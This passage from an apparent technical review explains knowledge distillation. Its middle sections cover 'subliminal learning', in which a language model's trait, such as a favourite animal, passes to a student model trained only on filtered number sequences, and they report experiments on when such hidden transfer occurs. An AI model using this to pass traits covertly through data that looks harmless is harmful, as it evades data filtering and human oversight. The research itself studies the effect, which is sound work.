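*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, but concentrated on small datasets. Again, agreement never reached 100%. However, across several dataset sizes, the more distillation increased a student's agreement with its teacher, compared with a student trained on the ordinary labels, the more it tended to improve accuracy. The two results are compatible. Moving towards a better-trained teacher helps a student that has too little data to do well alone, but a student that could already do as well as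 the teacher picks up the teacher's mistakes by copying it more closely.

### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

A student can also acquire traits from a teacher that seem absent from its training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, developed the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a model that, before training, named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of its answers. The figure was 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher and 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

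Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem as an explanation. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and that the teacher's training then changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs that the student will learn to match, taken at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes the student's parameters by

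ηJᵀJΔ,

and the dot product of this step with Δ is

η‖JΔ‖².

The inner product of the student's first step and the teacher's parameter change is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left all the matched outputs unchanged, to first order. Otherwise, the student's first step goes partly in the direction the teacher moved, whatever inputs the student trains on. If the teacher took one gradient step on some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss.

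A model with two parameters, u and v, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Suppose the trait is measured by u + 2v and the student is trained only to match the teacher's visible output, u + v. A teacher trained to raise the trait moves to u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, where the trait is 0.5 and the visible output is 0.3. Gradient descent on the visible output changes the student's u and v equally, so both stop at 0.15. The student then matches the visible output exactly and has a trait of 0.45, which is 90% of the teacher's, although it was never trained on the trait and did not recover the teacher's parameters. In a real network the derivatives depend on the starting point. From a different starting point, the trait might change with u − v instead, and the same training would leave it unchanged.

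The theorem covers one small training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run, using a small digit classifier introduced by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match only the three extra outputs on images of random noise, so its training includes no digit images or labels.

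Over 100 runs, the students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. At about 78% of the steps, the update that improved the match on noise also slightly improved digit classification. The update direction was almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075, so the improvement accumulated over many small steps.

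Kitkana and Arora then removed from each update the part that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the match on the three extra outputs improved just as fast as before. Two students can therefore fit the teacher's outputs equally well on the training inputs even if only one has learned to read digits.

### How much the networks have to share

In the digit experiment, a student with entirely different starting weights from the teacher's usually learns nothing useful. Li and colleagues measured 75.2% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones, using a network with one hidden layer. Random noise worked better than real digits as training input. They attribute this to the wider range of hidden responses that noise produces, and a similar explanation was given for why noisy queries helped to recover a teacher's weights.

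But the student need not share the whole network with the teacher. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random hidden layers and kept only the output weights it shared with the teacher. Students still learned to classify digits if there were enough extra outputs, and some did so even when they had a different number of layers or a convolutional architecture. Randomizing the weights on the ten digit outputs again reduced accuracy to chance, and doing the same to the weights on the extra outputs severely reduced it.

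The output weights matter because each extra output is a weighted sum of the 256 numbers in the last hidden layer. If teacher and student use the same weights, a student that matches the teacher's extra outputs has to produce similar hidden responses, and with 256 independent extra outputs it would have to produce identical ones. The student never trains its digit outputs, but they can classify digits correctly from these responses if their weights are close to those of the trained teacher. This route to transfer requires similar responses in the last hidden layer, but the weights of the earlier layers can be completely different.

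A shared start isn't sufficient either. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) mainly study quantum networks but include ordinary ones for comparison. They trained a network on digits and clothing, then made the teacher by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network before the swap and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. A student with four hidden units picked up about 41% of the teacher's tendency to confuse the two classes, and wider ones picked up less. Two small convolutional networks picked up essentially none, because the swap had barely changed the convolutional teachers' digit outputs and so little could be transmitted through J.

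Zhang and Chen also found that moving the teacher too far from the shared initial weights weakens the effect. In the digit experiment, the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher's change grew. The linear approximation fails for large changes, and many different parameter changes can then produce similar visible outputs. This might explain why starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't help the ResNet-20 students, whose teachers had trained for a long time.

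### Language models

Language models appear to depend less on shared starting weights than the theorem suggests. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used families of small models in which the starting weights, the order of the training data and the architecture could vary separately. The students learned from filtered number sequences. The table shows how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose in those cases.

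| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|--|--|--|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

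The effect is much stronger between copies of the same model, but it still occurs between models that share neither starting weights nor architecture. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after enough training to make the students worse at modelling ordinary text. In a second experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then passed between different models too, and copies had no consistent advantage.

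Some of the signal is in the data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers. These still produced 40–92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo. The random numbers did not depend on the prompt or on each other, so their frequencies alone must have carried that part of the transfer.

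Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that keeps a model's weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that precede a question. In one test with wolves, the student named the animal in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training and in 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A later post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that the effect appears at all ranks and with full training once the learning rate and the amount of data are right. Tang and colleagues also found it with full training and plain gradient descent. Its disappearance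 at some settings therefore seems to result from tuning, but its dependence on context suggests that a student can inherit a trait in one situation without becoming a general copy of its teacher.

The mechanism in the digit classifier may also differ from the one in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts the model's internal activity in one direction. If the digit classifier worked the same way, training only the student's biases should be enough to produce the effect, since biases add fixed amounts. But when only the biases were trained, the student's accuracy stayed near 10%.

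### Students that beat a flawed teacher

A planted teacher defines the correct outputs, so the generalisation error measures both how closely a student matches the teacher and how accurate the student is. These can differ when the teacher is a trained network, because it makes mistakes. In weak-to-strong training, for example, a larger student learns only from the outputs of a smaller, less accurate teacher, and sometimes becomes more accurate than the teacher.

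*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple version of this. Both networks have one hidden layer with fixed random input weights, so only the output weights are trained. The teacher has a limited number of units and learns the best output weights for the true target. The student is infinitely wide, starts with output weights of zero, and learns from the teacher's outputs by gradient descent with very small steps.

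The reason the student can win is mostly geometry. Scale the true target f\* so that its mean square is 1, and let ε be the teacher's mean squared error. The teacher's output is the closest approximation to f\* that its units allow, so its error is uncorrelated with its output. It follows that the teacher's output is

(1 − ε)f\* + r,

where r is uncorrelated with f\* and has a mean square of ε(1 − ε). If ε is 0.01, the teacher outputs 0.99 times the truth plus an error term with a mean square of 0.0099. Shrinking the truth by 1% costs only 0.0001, so r accounts for 99% of the teacher's error. A student that learned the first part and ignored r would have an error of 0.0001, or ε².

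Early stopping lets the student ignore most of the teacher's errors. As in lazy training, the student learns simple patterns (low-degree polynomials) before complex ones. With ReLU and d-dimensional inputs on a sphere, the time it takes to learn a pattern of degree k grows like dᵏ⁺¹. When d is 100, a target of degree 1 takes on the order of 10,000 units of time, and the degree-2 parts of the teacher's errors take about a million. If training stops between those times, the student has learned the target but little of the teacher's errors.

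At the start of training, the student outputs zero and its error is 1. In the example above, the error falls to the order of 0.0001 at the right stopping time, then rises to 0.01 if training never stops, because the student ends up reproducing the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette show that in their formulas the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's at any stopping time, whatever the activation or target. The student can't correct the factor of 0.99 because nothing in the labels distinguishes it from the truth.

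The gain depends on several conditions. For a target of a single degree k, the teacher needs many more than about dᵏ units. Otherwise its error stays of order 1, and squaring it does not meaningfully reduce it. If the target mixes patterns of several degrees, they can require different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller. The teacher's mistakes also have to be more complex than the target, because the student would learn simple mistakes as readily as the target itself. The ReLU results assume that the random features behave like normally distributed ones. This is unproven for the full two-stage procedure, but simulations agree closely with the formulas.

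The successful student in the example differs from its teacher by a mean square of about 0.0099, almost exactly as much as the teacher differs from the truth. We can infer little about the student's accuracy from this distance alone. Another student equally far from this teacher could have an error as high as about 0.04 if it exaggerated the teacher's mistakes instead of removing them. A student that recovered the teacher exactly would have the teacher's error of 0.01, a hundred times that of the successful student, which stopped early.
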